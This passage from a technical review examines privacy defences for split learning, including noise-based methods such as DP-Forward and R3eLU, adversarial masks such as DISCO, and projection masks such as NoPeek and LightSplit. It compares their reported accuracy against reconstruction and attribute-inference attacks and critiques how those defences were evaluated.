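3. It switches values off at random, a form of randomised response like Warner's survey. Larger values, or those that matter more to the prediction, have a better chance of staying on.
4. It adds Laplace noise with scale 2KC / ε to the values that stay on, and replaces any negative results with 0.

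Mao and colleagues split the total ε equally between the third and fourth steps. In their tests, the client and server hold different features of the same records, and a curious server tries to infer a property of the client's data. That property is the user's age in the film and book data, and an unknown patch of the picture in the image data.

| Data | Accuracy: no mask | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | Attack: no mask | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
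|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 56.6% | 50.7% | 50.6% | over 80% | 71.9% | 68.2% |
| BookCrossing (book ratings) | 61.7% | 59.3% | 58.4% | over 79% | 60.8% | 58.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 94.1% | 76.6% | over 94% | 55.7% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 74.4% | 65.3% | over 87% | 58.0% | 55.7% |

For the two recommendation tasks, accuracy means the share of tests in which the right item was among the top ten suggestions.

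On CIFAR-100 at ε = 4, the attack's success falls by about 29 points and accuracy by less than two. But the server also has its own features, which are not masked and probably account for much of the remaining accuracy. The formulas also suggest that the masked activations contribute little. On MovieLens the client sends 128 numbers, so K is 64 if the client keeps half of them, and C is 10. At a total ε of 1, even the strongest value stays on only 50.2% of the time, and the Laplace noise has a scale of 2,560 against values of at most 10. Such an output gives the server almost no information. Comparing these results with the accuracy of a server that ignores the client would show how much the masked activations add.

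Plain Laplace noise did about as well on BookCrossing. At ε = 1 it gave an accuracy of 58.0% and held the attack to 55.0%. R3eLU had a clearer advantage on the image datasets, where plain noise at the same ε left accuracy at 31% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-100.

InfoDecom, the method of Deng and colleagues, removes information from the image itself. The client divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequencies, as JPEG compression does. It discards the strongest low frequencies, which carry most of what people see, and passes the remaining 54 through layers trained to keep what the task needs and to make different images produce similar activations. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise, scaled according to how strongly the activations respond to small changes in the image. This guarantees a minimum error for any reconstruction but doesn't provide an ε.

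On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network cut after its first convolutional layer, InfoDecom reached 73.3% accuracy. Without the step that discards frequencies before noise is added, the same guarantee required more noise, and accuracy fell to 62.7%. The attacker's reconstruction error was almost identical (0.0849 without the step and 0.0843 with it).

The noise itself added little measured protection. Leaving it out lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.0843 to 0.0826. Discarding more frequencies had a much larger effect. With 41 frequencies left, the error rose to 0.150 and accuracy fell to 69.1%. With 32 left, accuracy fell to 36.5%.

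Deng and colleagues also define the private information that InfoDecom protects narrowly, as whether a person could recognise the image. They cite earlier work in which a network still recognised faces accurately after many frequencies had been removed, which suggests that a server might still infer gender or identity from an image that looks like static to a human. They tested only reconstruction, so they did not measure this risk.

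Wang and colleagues' method, PM-SFL, puts the randomness in the client's weights. The weights stay fixed at their starting values, and the client learns a probability of keeping each one. On every pass, it randomly keeps each weight or sets it to zero according to that probability, so the server doesn't know exactly which network produced the activations. On CIFAR-100, PM-SFL reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with 51.4% without protection, and the attacker's reconstructions were about as poor as with noise at ε = 0.1.

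This is the cheapest protection in this group, but the evidence for it is thin. Wang and colleagues tested one type of reconstruction attack, and neither membership nor attribute inference. Their differential-privacy result still requires the client to add Laplace noise, and the random weights then reduce ε to

ln((1 − cᵈ) e^ε + cᵈ)

where d is the number of weights and c, which is below 0.5, is the smallest probability of keeping or dropping any of them. With only 20 weights, cᵈ is already less than one in a million, so for any realistic network the reduction is practically zero. PM-SFL's protection is therefore empirical, and a better attack could overturn it.

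The method's accuracy gains on other data also don't come from the random weights. On handwriting from 190 people, the full method scored 81.9%, compared with 78.5% for ordinary training. But a version with random weights and no personalisation for each client scored only 68.4%, below the 74.3% for clients that did not pool their layers.

### Noise in language models

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In DP-Forward, the client runs a text through some of these layers, scales the result to a fixed length, adds Gaussian noise and sends it to the server, which runs the remaining layers. The client can add noise this way both in training and later on new texts, whereas DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, adds noise to gradients and leaves the embeddings of new texts exposed.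 *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* describes Split-and-Denoise, which also adds noise to embeddings before sending them.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With noise on BERT's final output, the results were:

| ε for each text | Limit for a two-way guess | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on IMDb |
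|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 66.9% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 77.4% | 70.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 87.4% | 81.1% |
| No noise | – | 91.8% | 83.8% |

The classifier becomes useful only at values of ε where the formal limit is close to 100%. Du and colleagues argue that these values are not large for such a complex task, and cite work that classes any ε below 10 as strong privacy. That threshold is a convention and doesn't change what an attacker can do under the definition.

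The true guarantee is probably even weaker. Du and colleagues report a noise variance of about 0.6 at ε = 8, but a sensitivity of 2 requires about 1.4. With that much noise, the calculation used above for smiles and frowns gives a maximum accuracy of about 80% on evenly divided reviews, and both results at ε = 8 exceed it.

DP-Forward's headline comparison with DP-SGD uses a different ε, which assumes that a trusted intermediary shuffles the noisy texts of many users. The server then cannot tell who sent which text, so the guarantee for the training set as a whole is much stronger. At ε ≈ 1 by this measure, noise on the final output gave 88.7% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 86.5% for DP-SGD. Without shuffling, DP-Forward needed an ε between 8 and 12 to reach the same accuracy. In ordinary split learning, the server has to return a gradient to each client, so it normally knows who sent what,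 and the weaker guarantee applies.

Even so, the noise defeated the attacks that Du and colleagues tried. The most convincing result is for attribute inference, where an attacker trained a classifier on noisy embeddings of reviews to infer the film's genre. Without protection, the classifier was right 68.7% of the time. With noise at a shuffled ε of about 8, it predicted "action" almost every time and was right 27.6% of the time, no better than a blind guess. At the same ε, sentiment accuracy on SST-2 was 90.6%, only about a point below the model without noise. A likely explanation is that training makes sentiment take up most of a fixed-length vector, so the noise obscures weaker features such as genre first. If so, an attribute closely tied to the task would get much less protection.

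Noise is less practical against reconstruction, because it left the classifier close to useless. Adding it to the lowest layer cut the share of words an attacker could recover from 100% to between 12% and 25%, depending on the data and the attack. But at the same ε, it also reduced sentiment accuracy to 62.8% on SST-2 and 50% on IMDb.

Adding noise to the final output reduced the accuracy of membership inference attacks from about 65% to about 50%. The attacker saw only the finished model's predictions and applied a simple cut-off to their confidence. The test did not cover a server that receives the activations themselves, which has more information to use in an attack.

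### Sending the same record again

Each ε so far has covered one output, but during training the client sends activations for the same photo on every pass through the album. If the client draws fresh noise each time, the server can average the copies. Averaging fifty copies of the same activations reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about seven.

In the simplest accounting, k outputs with a guarantee of ε each have a combined guarantee of kε. Fifty passes at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 5, which raises the limit on a membership guess from 52.5% to 99.3%. Mao and colleagues use a tighter rule, the strong composition theorem. For T outputs from the same data it gives a total of

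ε √(2T ln(1/δ)) + εT (e^ε − 1)

With T = 50, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the total is about 3.9 and the limit is still 98%.

Real training can take far more passes. Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 rounds, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round and making five passes through their data. An average client therefore sends each image about 500 times. If ε = 0.1 applies to each sending, as their definition implies, simply adding these up gives a total ε of 50.

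The client can instead fix a total budget in advance and divide it among the training steps. Mao and colleagues suggest giving half of the budget to the first step, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the sum never exceeds the total. But the twentieth step gets only about a millionth of the budget, so its output is almost pure noise. Du and colleagues limit the number of passes to three.

They also point out that the client can avoid this problem entirely by freezing its layers, computing the noisy activations once, and reusing the same copy in every pass. The server learns nothing new from seeing an identical copy again. But frozen layers cannot adapt to the task, which usually lowers accuracy.

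In split inference, a phone that sends each new photo once incurs the privacy loss for that photo only once. But the loss can still add up across several photos of the same person, since each one gives the server another noisy observation of that person's gender.

### The client's weights need their own mask

Many systems also share the client's layers. In split federated learning, each client uploads its layers after several rounds so that a server can average them (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*). In Pham and colleagues' system, each client passes its layers to the next client.

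Noise on the activations does not protect these weights. The client adds the noise after its layers have processed the original photo, and it uses the original photo to update those layers. If the client has a single layer that multiplies the input x by weights W, and the server returns the gradient g for the cut layer, then the gradient for the weights is g multiplied by x. The server already knows g, so if it sees the weight gradient for one photo, it can divide by g and recover x exactly, however noisy the activations were. An update based on many photos mixes them together, which makes recovery harder, but the activation noise does not add to that difficulty.

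Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method. If the server could see how the client adjusts the scores behind its keep-or-drop probabilities, it could work backwards through the layers to the original input. Their clients therefore upload only a keep-or-drop choice for each weight, sampled from those probabilities.

Clients can avoid sharing trained weights by freezing their layers, which also solves the problem of repeated sending. *Power Mechanism* (2025) proposes a formal guarantee for clients that share embeddings instead of weights. If clients do share trained weights, those weights need separate noise or secure aggregation. According to *Guarding the Middle* (2026), most work on federated split learning has protected either the model or the activations, but not both.

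When clients mask both activations and weights, the two ε values add up, so the weaker guarantee, which has the larger ε, mostly determines the total. In the test where ε = 0.1 stopped reconstruction, Wang and colleagues protected the weights with ε = 5. For a server that sees both outputs, the total is 5.1, so the limit on the accuracy of its membership guess is 99.4%, compared with 52.5% for ε = 0.1 alone.

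## Can a mask hide one chosen attribute and keep the task?

Random noise obscures the smile along with everything else in the activations. If the phone's owner mainly wants to hide one attribute, such as gender, the client can instead train its layers to leave it out. The usual method is adversarial training, also called adversarial representation learning, in which the designers build their own attacker and train the mask to defeat it.

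### Training against a stand-in attacker

The method uses three networks. The mask runs on the phone and turns a photo into activations. The server's network uses them to predict whether the person is smiling, and a stand-in attacker uses them to predict the person's gender. The stand-in exists only during training, which requires photos labelled with both smile and gender. Training repeats three steps:

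1. The stand-in adjusts its weights to predict gender more accurately.
2. The server adjusts its weights to recognise smiles more accurately.
3. The mask adjusts its weights so that the server does better and the stand-in does worse.

The full objective is

min over M and S of [ L_smile(S(M(x))) − λ × min over A of L_gender(A(M(x))) ]

where x is a photo, M is the mask, S is the server's network and A is an attacker. Each L is an average cross-entropy loss, which for one photo is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right answer. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30.

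The smile loss keeps the activations useful for the task. The inner minimum is the gender loss of the best possible attacker trained on this mask's output, and the minus sign means that training the mask pushes that loss up. The weight λ sets how much smile accuracy the designers give up for privacy. In *Mitigating Attribute Inference in Split Learning via Channel Pruning and Adversarial Training*, Alhindi, Al-Ahmadi and Ben Ismail (2026) tried values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and found that 0.5 usually gave the best balance.

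Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, worked out what the inner minimum measures when the attacker is ideal:

loss of the best attacker = H(gender) − I(gender; activations)

H is an attacker's uncertainty about gender before seeing the activations, which is 0.69 if men and women are equally common. I is the mutual information, the amount by which the activations reduce that uncertainty. Raising the best attacker's loss is therefore the same as removing information about gender from the activations. Once I reaches zero, no attacker can do better than guessing without the activations.

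Without the smile loss, the mask could reach this point by sending the same numbers for every photo. Pittaluga and colleagues found that training often collapsed into this useless solution even when they required the mask's outputs to vary, because a mask could meet that requirement with values that varied across positions in the image but were the same for every photo. They prevented this by normalising each position separately after every layer of the mask.

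### Why the stand-in can mislead

In practice, training never finds the best attacker. The stand-in trains for a few steps, then the mask changes and what the stand-in has learned is partly out of date. Its accuracy may stay low only because the mask keeps changing.

Pittaluga and colleagues tested this with photos of places. They trained one mask to hide whether a photo showed an army base while keeping airport terminals recognisable, and another to do the reverse. They then held the masks fixed and trained new classifiers on the masked images until the classifiers stopped improving. When the masks came from the standard form of adversarial training, the new classifiers recovered much of the accuracy lost by the classifier each mask was trained against. A photo contains many redundant clues to what it shows, so a mask that removes the clues one classifier relies on can leave clues that another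 classifier can learn to use.

The objective also rewards a mask for making the stand-in consistently wrong, which still reveals the attribute. Suppose the stand-in gives the right gender a probability of only 10% for every photo. Its loss is 2.30, far above the 0.69 it would get by giving each gender 50%, but an attacker could reverse its answers and be right every time.

To avoid this, Pittaluga and colleagues update the mask as if the right answer were the opposite of what the stand-in currently predicts. This lowers the stand-in's confidence whether its prediction is right or wrong. Masks trained this way hid the attribute much better from new classifiers. Maximum-entropy methods have the same aim, but they train the mask directly to make the stand-in uncertain.

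*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) compared several ways of hiding an attribute and found that, despite these difficulties, adversarial training methods often gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

### How DISCO switches off channels

In ordinary adversarial training, the same layers have to extract useful features and hide the private attribute. Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2020), in *DISCO*, give the second job to a separate network. Their method works on channels, the small grids of numbers that make up the output of a convolutional layer. Each channel records where in the photo a certain pattern appears. For each photo:

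1. The phone runs the photo through its ordinary layers.
2. A second network, the filter, takes all the resulting channels and gives each one a score.
3. The phone sets a fixed fraction of the channels to zero, based on their scores. This fraction is the pruning ratio.
4. The phone sends the remaining channels to the server.

The scores depend on the photo, so the phone may switch off a channel for one face and keep it for another.

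With C for the phone's ordinary layers and F for the filter, the objective becomes

min over F of [ ρ × min over C and S of L_smile − min over A of L_gender ]

The phone's ordinary layers and the server's network train only to recognise smiles. Only the filter trains against the attacker, with ρ as the weight on the task. This separation lets a company train one filter to hide race and another to hide gender, and choose between them later. The company can also change the pruning ratio without retraining the filter, if the server's network has trained with several ratios.

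The drawback is that the phone has to run an extra network. Singh and colleagues based their filter on ResNet-18, the same design as the main model. Alhindi and colleagues object that this greatly increases the client's work.

### What DISCO achieved

Singh and colleagues tested DISCO on two sets of face photos, with ResNet-18 cut after its fourth block. On FairFace, the task was to recognise gender and the private attribute was race. On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles and the private attribute was gender. They compared DISCO with two earlier adversarial methods, a maximum-entropy method by Roy and Boddeti and one that Kim and colleagues designed to remove bias from training data.

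| Method | FairFace: race attack | FairFace: gender task | CelebA: gender attack | CelebA: smile task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 31.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% | 91.6% |
| Roy and Boddeti | 23.6% | 80.2% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 19.3% | 81.5% | 67.5% | 90.5% |
| DISCO | 19.0% | 81.5% | 61.2% | 91.0% |

DISCO lowered task accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset. It also reduced both attacks to about the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. That guess would be right for about 19% of the photos in FairFace, which sorts people into seven race groups, and for about 61% of the photos in CelebA's standard test set, where the majority show women.

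However, the attack on FairFace was weak even without a mask. It was right 31.9% of the time, an advantage of only 0.16 over guessing, which is right 19% of the time. Song and Shmatikov's attack inferred race with an advantage of 0.34 on another set of faces. Alhindi and colleagues' attacker correctly inferred race from unmasked FairFace activations more than 90% of the time, and could still easily infer gender from DISCO's output on CelebA. They cut the network at a different point, which may account for some of the difference, but DISCO was probably tested against an attacker far from the best available.

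DISCO's results against earlier methods were also mixed. On FairFace, it barely improved on Kim and colleagues' method. Its advantage was clearer on CelebA, where Roy and Boddeti's method made gender easier to infer than it was with no mask. Singh and colleagues note that the stand-in attackers performed close to chance against all the adversarial methods, and warn that judging a mask by its stand-in attacker can give a false sense of privacy.

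To prevent reconstruction, another version of DISCO was trained against a stand-in attacker that tried to rebuild the photo. This version first divides the photo into 64 pieces so that different channels carry different parts of the image. Otherwise the channels would largely repeat one another, and an attacker could rebuild the whole photo from the channels the mask leaves. The similarity of the rebuilt photos to the originals (1 means identical) fell from 0.88 without a mask to 0.38 with DISCO, compared with 0.68 with an ordinary adversarial mask. Task accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.7% with DISCO.

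Those scores come from an attack that searches for an image whose activations match the ones it received. Singh and colleagues report that a decoder trained on pairs of photos and activations rebuilt images from DISCO's output much better than this search did, while the search worked better against the other methods. DISCO's 0.38 therefore comes from the weaker of the two attacks on it. Singh and colleagues add that the decoder's images were realistic but did not preserve the person's identity.

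### Is noise really so much worse?

Singh and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise, increasing it until the attacker could no longer reconstruct the photo. This took a standard deviation of 400, at which point task accuracy was close to chance.

This test says little about hiding a single attribute, which Du and colleagues' noise did at little cost to accuracy.

Alhindi and colleagues made a more relevant comparison on FairFace, where a noise-based method and DISCO both held one attacker to about 20% accuracy at inferring race. The noise reduced accuracy on the gender task from 84% to 69%, while DISCO and the other learned masks kept it between 81% and 83%. This supports learned masks, at least against that attacker.

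### Does adversarial training do the hiding?

DISCO combines adversarial training with switching off channels, so its results do not show how much each contributes. Alhindi and colleagues added the two parts one at a time to a split ResNet-18, with the same tasks and private attributes.

Adversarial training alone lowered the accuracy of the race attack on FairFace by only 7 points and that of the gender attack on CelebA by only 1 point, from starting levels above 90%. With pruning added, attack accuracy fell by about 70 points on FairFace and 37 points on CelebA. Task accuracy dropped from 84% to about 81% on FairFace and stayed at 91% on CelebA.

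Their pruning is simpler than DISCO's and adds no network to the phone. Each channel already has a scaling factor, a number by which the network multiplies that channel's values. A penalty during training pushes these factors towards zero, so only channels that help enough to offset the penalty keep large factors. At regular intervals the method switches off the channels with the smallest factors, although later training can reactivate them.

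The pruning step does not score channels by how much they reveal about race or gender, so much of the protection may come from sending less information of any kind. But the comparison does not include pruning alone, so pruning may instead work only in combination with adversarial training.

Another of their tests casts doubt on the attack scores. The task was to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes, and the private attribute was whether a picture showed a living thing. The class determines the attribute: a horse, for example, is always a living thing. The masked network predicted the right class about 81% of the time, so the server could infer the attribute correctly at least that often. Yet the attack scored only 58%, slightly worse than the 60% it would get by always answering "living", since six of the ten classes are animals.

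When Alhindi and colleagues trained the attacker with the same learning rate (the size of each training step) as the client's model, its accuracy rose to 95%. The mask had therefore not hidden the attribute, and the earlier attack had failed to find it. A real attacker can try many learning rates, so the higher figure is more realistic.

### Attributes tied to the task

Living and non-living things are an extreme case, but many private attributes overlap with the task to some degree. Suppose half of all people are smiling, and 80% of them have their mouths open, compared with 20% of everyone else. A server that knows only who is smiling can then guess whether a person's mouth is open with 80% accuracy. No mask can push the attack's accuracy below 80% while leaving smiles perfectly recognisable.

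Singh and colleagues tested two attributes on CelebA, again with smiling as the task:

| Private attribute | Attack: no mask | Attack: DISCO | Smile accuracy: no mask | Smile accuracy: DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 81.4% | 78.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| Big nose | 61.6% | 55.9% | 89.6% | 89.3% |

Assuming a blind guess is right half the time, DISCO reduced the attack's advantage from 0.63 to 0.57 for open mouths and from 0.23 to 0.12 for big noses. About half of the original advantage remained for noses, though Singh and colleagues call that result near-perfect privacy. The small reduction for mouths is to be expected, since the server needs to see the mouth to recognise a smile.

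Smile accuracy rose by 1.4 points when DISCO was set to hide whether the mouth was open. Hiding information should not normally help the server, so the gain may be variation between training runs. If so, DISCO's loss of 0.6 points in the main CelebA test is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Covering the regions that only the attacker needs

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) presents a mask for split inference that companies can add to a trained model without retraining it. The mask uses class activation maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of an image most influence a network's prediction.

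In their experiments the server has to recognise whether a person is wearing lipstick, and the attacker wants to know whether the person is wearing a hat. The designers build the mask as follows:

1. They train a stand-in attacker to detect hats from the client's activations.
2. For each training photo, they make one heat map for the stand-in and another for the server.
3. They black out or blur the regions that matter to the stand-in but not to the server. If a region matters to both, they leave it visible to protect the task.
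4. They repeat the second and third steps on the edited photo, because the stand-in may now rely on a different region.
5. They run the original and edited photos through the client's layers, which gives pairs of activations.
6. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again, to turn the original activations into the edited ones.

In use, the phone runs a new photo through its usual layers, passes the activations through the autoencoder and sends the result. It doesn't need heat maps or edited photos for this.

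Designers who do not know what the attacker wants can hide everything outside the regions the server uses. Higgins and colleagues also tested this version.

The results vary widely. All the test sets were balanced, so a blind guess is right 50% of the time. These are some of the 44 combinations of network, cut and settings that they report:

| Network and cut | What the mask covers | Lipstick task: before | After | Hat attack: before | After |
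|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, block 8 | Attacker's regions, blacked out | 84% | 85% | 73% | 50% |
| ResNet50, block 4 | Same settings | 84% | 75% | 71% | 53% |
| ResNet50, block 12 | Same settings | 85% | 77% | 72% | 65% |
| ResNet50, block 8 | Attacker's regions, blurred | 88% | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| VGG16, layer 4 | Attacker's regions, blacked out | 89% | 89% | 94% | 83% |
| VGG16, layer 12 | Attacker's regions, blacked out | 89% | 66% | 89% | 73% |
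| ResNet50, block 4 | All regions the task does not use, blacked out | 84% | 48% | 87% | 51% |

In the first row, the best case, the attacker did no better than guessing and the task lost no performance. Moving the cut in either direction with the same settings lowered task performance by eight or nine points. Blurring often barely reduced the attacker's success, and in the VGG16 network cut at layer 12, the mask lowered the server's performance more than the attacker's. Hiding everything the task did not seem to need usually destroyed task performance too, which suggests the server relies on context outside the regions its heat map highlights.

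Small test sets make the finer differences unreliable. The ResNet50 tests used 200 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The VGG16 tests used 400 images, which reduces the margin to about five points. The fall from 73% to 50% is too large to be sampling error alone, but it is one of the best of 44 results. The attacker in that row was relatively weak even before the mask, since other attackers detected hats 88% to 90% of the time at the same cut.

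Higgins and colleagues tested only hats and lipstick, a favourable pair because they occupy different parts of a photo, so a mask can cover one and leave the other. But clues to gender or race are spread across the whole face, including the mouth that a smile detector needs.

The mask also seems to have been tested only against attackers that never trained on its output. Higgins and colleagues built the mask using one attacker and tested it with another, which checks that the protection is not specific to one network. But they describe no retraining on masked activations, and they reused the same attacker weights when they compared their mask with a simpler one based on principal component analysis. They acknowledge that a strong attacker could always retrain and would then have an advantage over the server, which cannot retrain under their method. The 50% in the best case may therefore mean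 only that the masked activations were unfamiliar to the attacker. Pittaluga and colleagues' experiments suggest that a retrained classifier would find other clues.

Their evidence on reconstruction is even weaker because it comes from a single photo. At VGG16's fourth convolutional layer, the mask reduced the rebuilt photo's similarity to the original from 0.75–0.80 to about 0.18.

### Attributes that nobody chose to hide

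A mask trained to hide one attribute may leave others readable. In *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks* (2021), adversarial training made gender harder to infer from face photos while preserving smile recognition, but makeup and lipstick remained readable. Both are strong clues to gender, so an attacker could infer lipstick and use it to guess gender. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) tested a maximum-entropy mask against four sensitive attributes and found that for two of them, the attacker gained more from the activations than the server gained for its task.

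## Can a mask work without knowing what the attacker wants?

A phone's owner usually cannot list every attribute a server might try to infer, and a mask trained to hide gender can still let the server detect lipstick. Some masks avoid this problem by discarding whatever the task does not need. Others keep most of the information but scramble it with a secret that only the client holds. In their basic form, neither kind needs photos labelled with private attributes. As with adversarial masks, an attribute closely tied to the task still leaks. In the experiments below, researchers tested these masks against attribute inference or reconstruction, but not against membership inference.

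### Making activations depend less on the photo

NoPeek, which Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the client's layers so that the activations have a low distance correlation with the input. Distance correlation is high when photos that differ a lot also tend to produce very different activations.

To compute it for a batch of photos, let aᵢⱼ be the distance between photos i and j, and bᵢⱼ the distance between their activations. From each distance, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the overall average. This gives Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ, and

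dCor = √[ Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²) ]

Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1. Over a whole population, it is 0 only if the photos and the activations are statistically independent, whereas ordinary correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line.

NoPeek adds this measure to the usual training loss:

L = L_smile + α × dCor(photos, activations)

The weight α sets how much priority training gives to privacy. Activations fully independent of the photo would reveal nothing about it, including the smile, so in a useful network the dependence always stays above 0.

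A distance correlation slightly above 0 guarantees very little. Suppose 10,000 independent yes-or-no features describe a photo, each equally likely to be yes or no, and one of them is gender. If the phone sends only the gender, the server learns it every time, but the distance correlation is only about 0.1 because a single feature barely changes the distance between two photos.

A low value doesn't rule out reconstruction either. Encryption makes the distances between outputs almost unrelated to the distances between inputs, but anyone with the key can recover the input exactly. A trained network might likewise scramble photos in a way that another network can learn to reverse.

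In *The Art of Mixology*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) place NoPeek among methods meant to make activations harder to invert. They describe these methods' protection as typically heuristic and warn that it can greatly reduce accuracy. The gender example shows why attribute inference would need its own test even if NoPeek completely prevented reconstruction.

### Removing what the server's next layer ignores

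The server usually starts by multiplying the activations by a fixed matrix of weights. Suppose the result depends only on the sum of two activations. If the phone computes 5 and 1, it can send 3 and 3 instead. The sum is still 6, but the values sent don't reveal that the original two differed by 4.

*Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks* applies this idea to whole layers. The tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits the space of activations into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. Each direction has a singular value sₖ, which measures how strongly the server's weight matrix W responds to it. The phone writes its activations z as

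z = Σ αₖvₖ, where αₖ = vₖᵀz

and changes some of the coefficients αₖ to new values α′ₖ. This changes the output of the server's layer by

‖Wz − Wz′‖ = √( Σ sₖ² (αₖ − α′ₖ)² )

Setting a coefficient to zero therefore doesn't change the layer's output when the corresponding singular value is zero. Later layers receive only that output, so they aren't affected either. The phone can then remove the directions with the smallest remaining singular values until the change in the output reaches a chosen limit.

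This order provably removes the most information for a given change in the output if the activations are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the company has to train its network to produce activations that roughly do. During training, the company also removes varying amounts of the signal so that the server's layers learn to work with less of it.

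In the CelebA test, the phone ran three convolutional layers, and the server's next layer had 128 outputs. The activations contained more than 2,000 numbers, but at most 128 directions in them could affect that layer's outputs. The researchers kept only one direction, so the phone needed to send just one number per photo.

With that single number, the server recognised smiles more accurately than it did with a mask trained adversarially to hide gender. Attacks on most other attributes did worse, including those on makeup and lipstick, which the adversarial mask had left exposed. The exceptions were high cheekbones and an open mouth, both common in smiling faces.

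The test is fairly demanding, because the attacker knew the mask and trained a new classifier on masked activations for each attribute. But smile recognition is an easy case. A single number that separates smiles from other expressions is almost the answer, so the phone has already done most of the classification. A task with many classes will usually need more directions, and each one may carry private information.

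The researchers also compared the methods on handwritten digits and two other sets of faces, where the private attribute was the writer, the person's race or the person's identity. Their mask gave a better balance between privacy and task accuracy than adversarial training in most cases. Removing only the directions that have no effect on the next layer lowered the attack's accuracy at every cut without reducing task accuracy. Allowing a loss of 1% or 5% in task accuracy lowered the attack's accuracy further. They tested only attribute inference.

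The part of this protection that leaves the model's output unchanged removes only what the server's next layer would have discarded anyway. Song and Shmatikov found that private information can remain as far as a network's last hidden layer, so this masking can leave some of it exposed.

### Keeping the directions that vary most

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions without looking at the server's weights. It finds the directions in which activations vary most across a set of photos. Higgins and colleagues used it as a baseline for their autoencoder mask. The phone keeps the first k directions u₁ to uₖ and sends

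z′ = z̄ + Σ (uᵢᵀ(z − z̄)) uᵢ

where z̄ is the average activation vector. This protects an attribute only if the task depends on the strongest directions and the attribute does not.

Whether that holds depends on the cut. Higgins and colleagues again used lipstick as the task and hats as the private attribute, with a split ResNet50:

| Cut | Lipstick task | Hat attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block 4 | Close to normal with enough components | Falls, but stays above chance |
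| Block 8 | Recovers as components are added | Recovers too, leaving little or no protection |
| Block 12 | Normal with only 5 components | Chance |

The result at block 12 may be good because the network has by then discarded most variation unrelated to lipstick. But ResNet50 has only 16 blocks, so the phone would have to run most of the network. Higgins and colleagues prefer their autoencoder because its best results came at earlier cuts.

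The attack is also weak evidence because the attacker had apparently never trained on PCA's output. Five numbers can easily encode whether someone is wearing a hat, and a retrained attacker might recover it. The PCA test covered attribute inference but not reconstruction.

### Random projections

*LightSplit* chooses the directions at random. Before training, the server generates k perpendicular directions of length 1, stores them as the columns of a matrix R and sends R to every client. A client with activations z then sends

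z̃ = Rᵀz

which contains only k numbers. The server expands them to the original size, either by computing Rz̃ or with a small trained network. Neither method can recover the part of z that lies outside the k directions.

The task can survive because, after rescaling, a projection onto enough random directions roughly preserves the distances between a set of points. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, and the number of directions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Preserving distances also limits privacy, because if smiling and frowning faces stay apart, so do any other groups that were equally far apart before, such as men and women.

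The designers therefore add a penalty that pulls together the activations of photos with the same label:

L = L_task + λ × Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ ‖z̃ᵢ − μ_c‖²

The inner sum covers the n_c photos of class c in the batch, and μ_c is their average projected activation. If every smiling photo produced the same numbers, the server would learn only that the person was smiling. The client computes this penalty itself, so its labels stay private.

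The main attack, SDAR, trained on the projected activations. These results are for CIFAR-10, with the client sending one eighth as many numbers.

| Mask | Task accuracy | Similarity of SDAR's reconstructions (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 0.83 |
| Learned compression | 86.6% | 0.68 |
| Random projection | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| Random projection, λ = 0.01 | 80.7% | 0.37 |

The accuracies and similarities come from different networks because the designers ran each attack in its original set-up, so the table gives only a rough idea of the trade-off. With λ = 0.1, the similarity rose again to 0.53, although those reconstructions were the worst by another measure that is closer to human perception.

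Sending less data does not guarantee better privacy. Learned compression sends about as much data as the other mask. A compressor trained for the task keeps more accuracy but also preserves more of the image. Another attack, FORA, produced better reconstructions from the compressor's output than from unmasked activations.

Masking lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 59.5% without a mask. An eightfold reduction lowered it to 52.8% when the server used the fixed expansion and 56.5% when it used the trained one. A 32-fold reduction lowered it to 51.3% and 52.5%, respectively. These last two figures are 86–88% of the original accuracy, well below the "more than 95%" in the paper's summary.

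These figures are for clients that share their first layers. When each client kept its own first layers, a penalty of λ = 0.01 with the fixed expansion reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by a third.

A third attack, UnSplit, produced a black image for every masked digit or piece of clothing, and its scores were identical across every level of compression, every penalty and five other random projections. The attack had evidently broken down, so its scores do not measure how much information the masked activations still contained.

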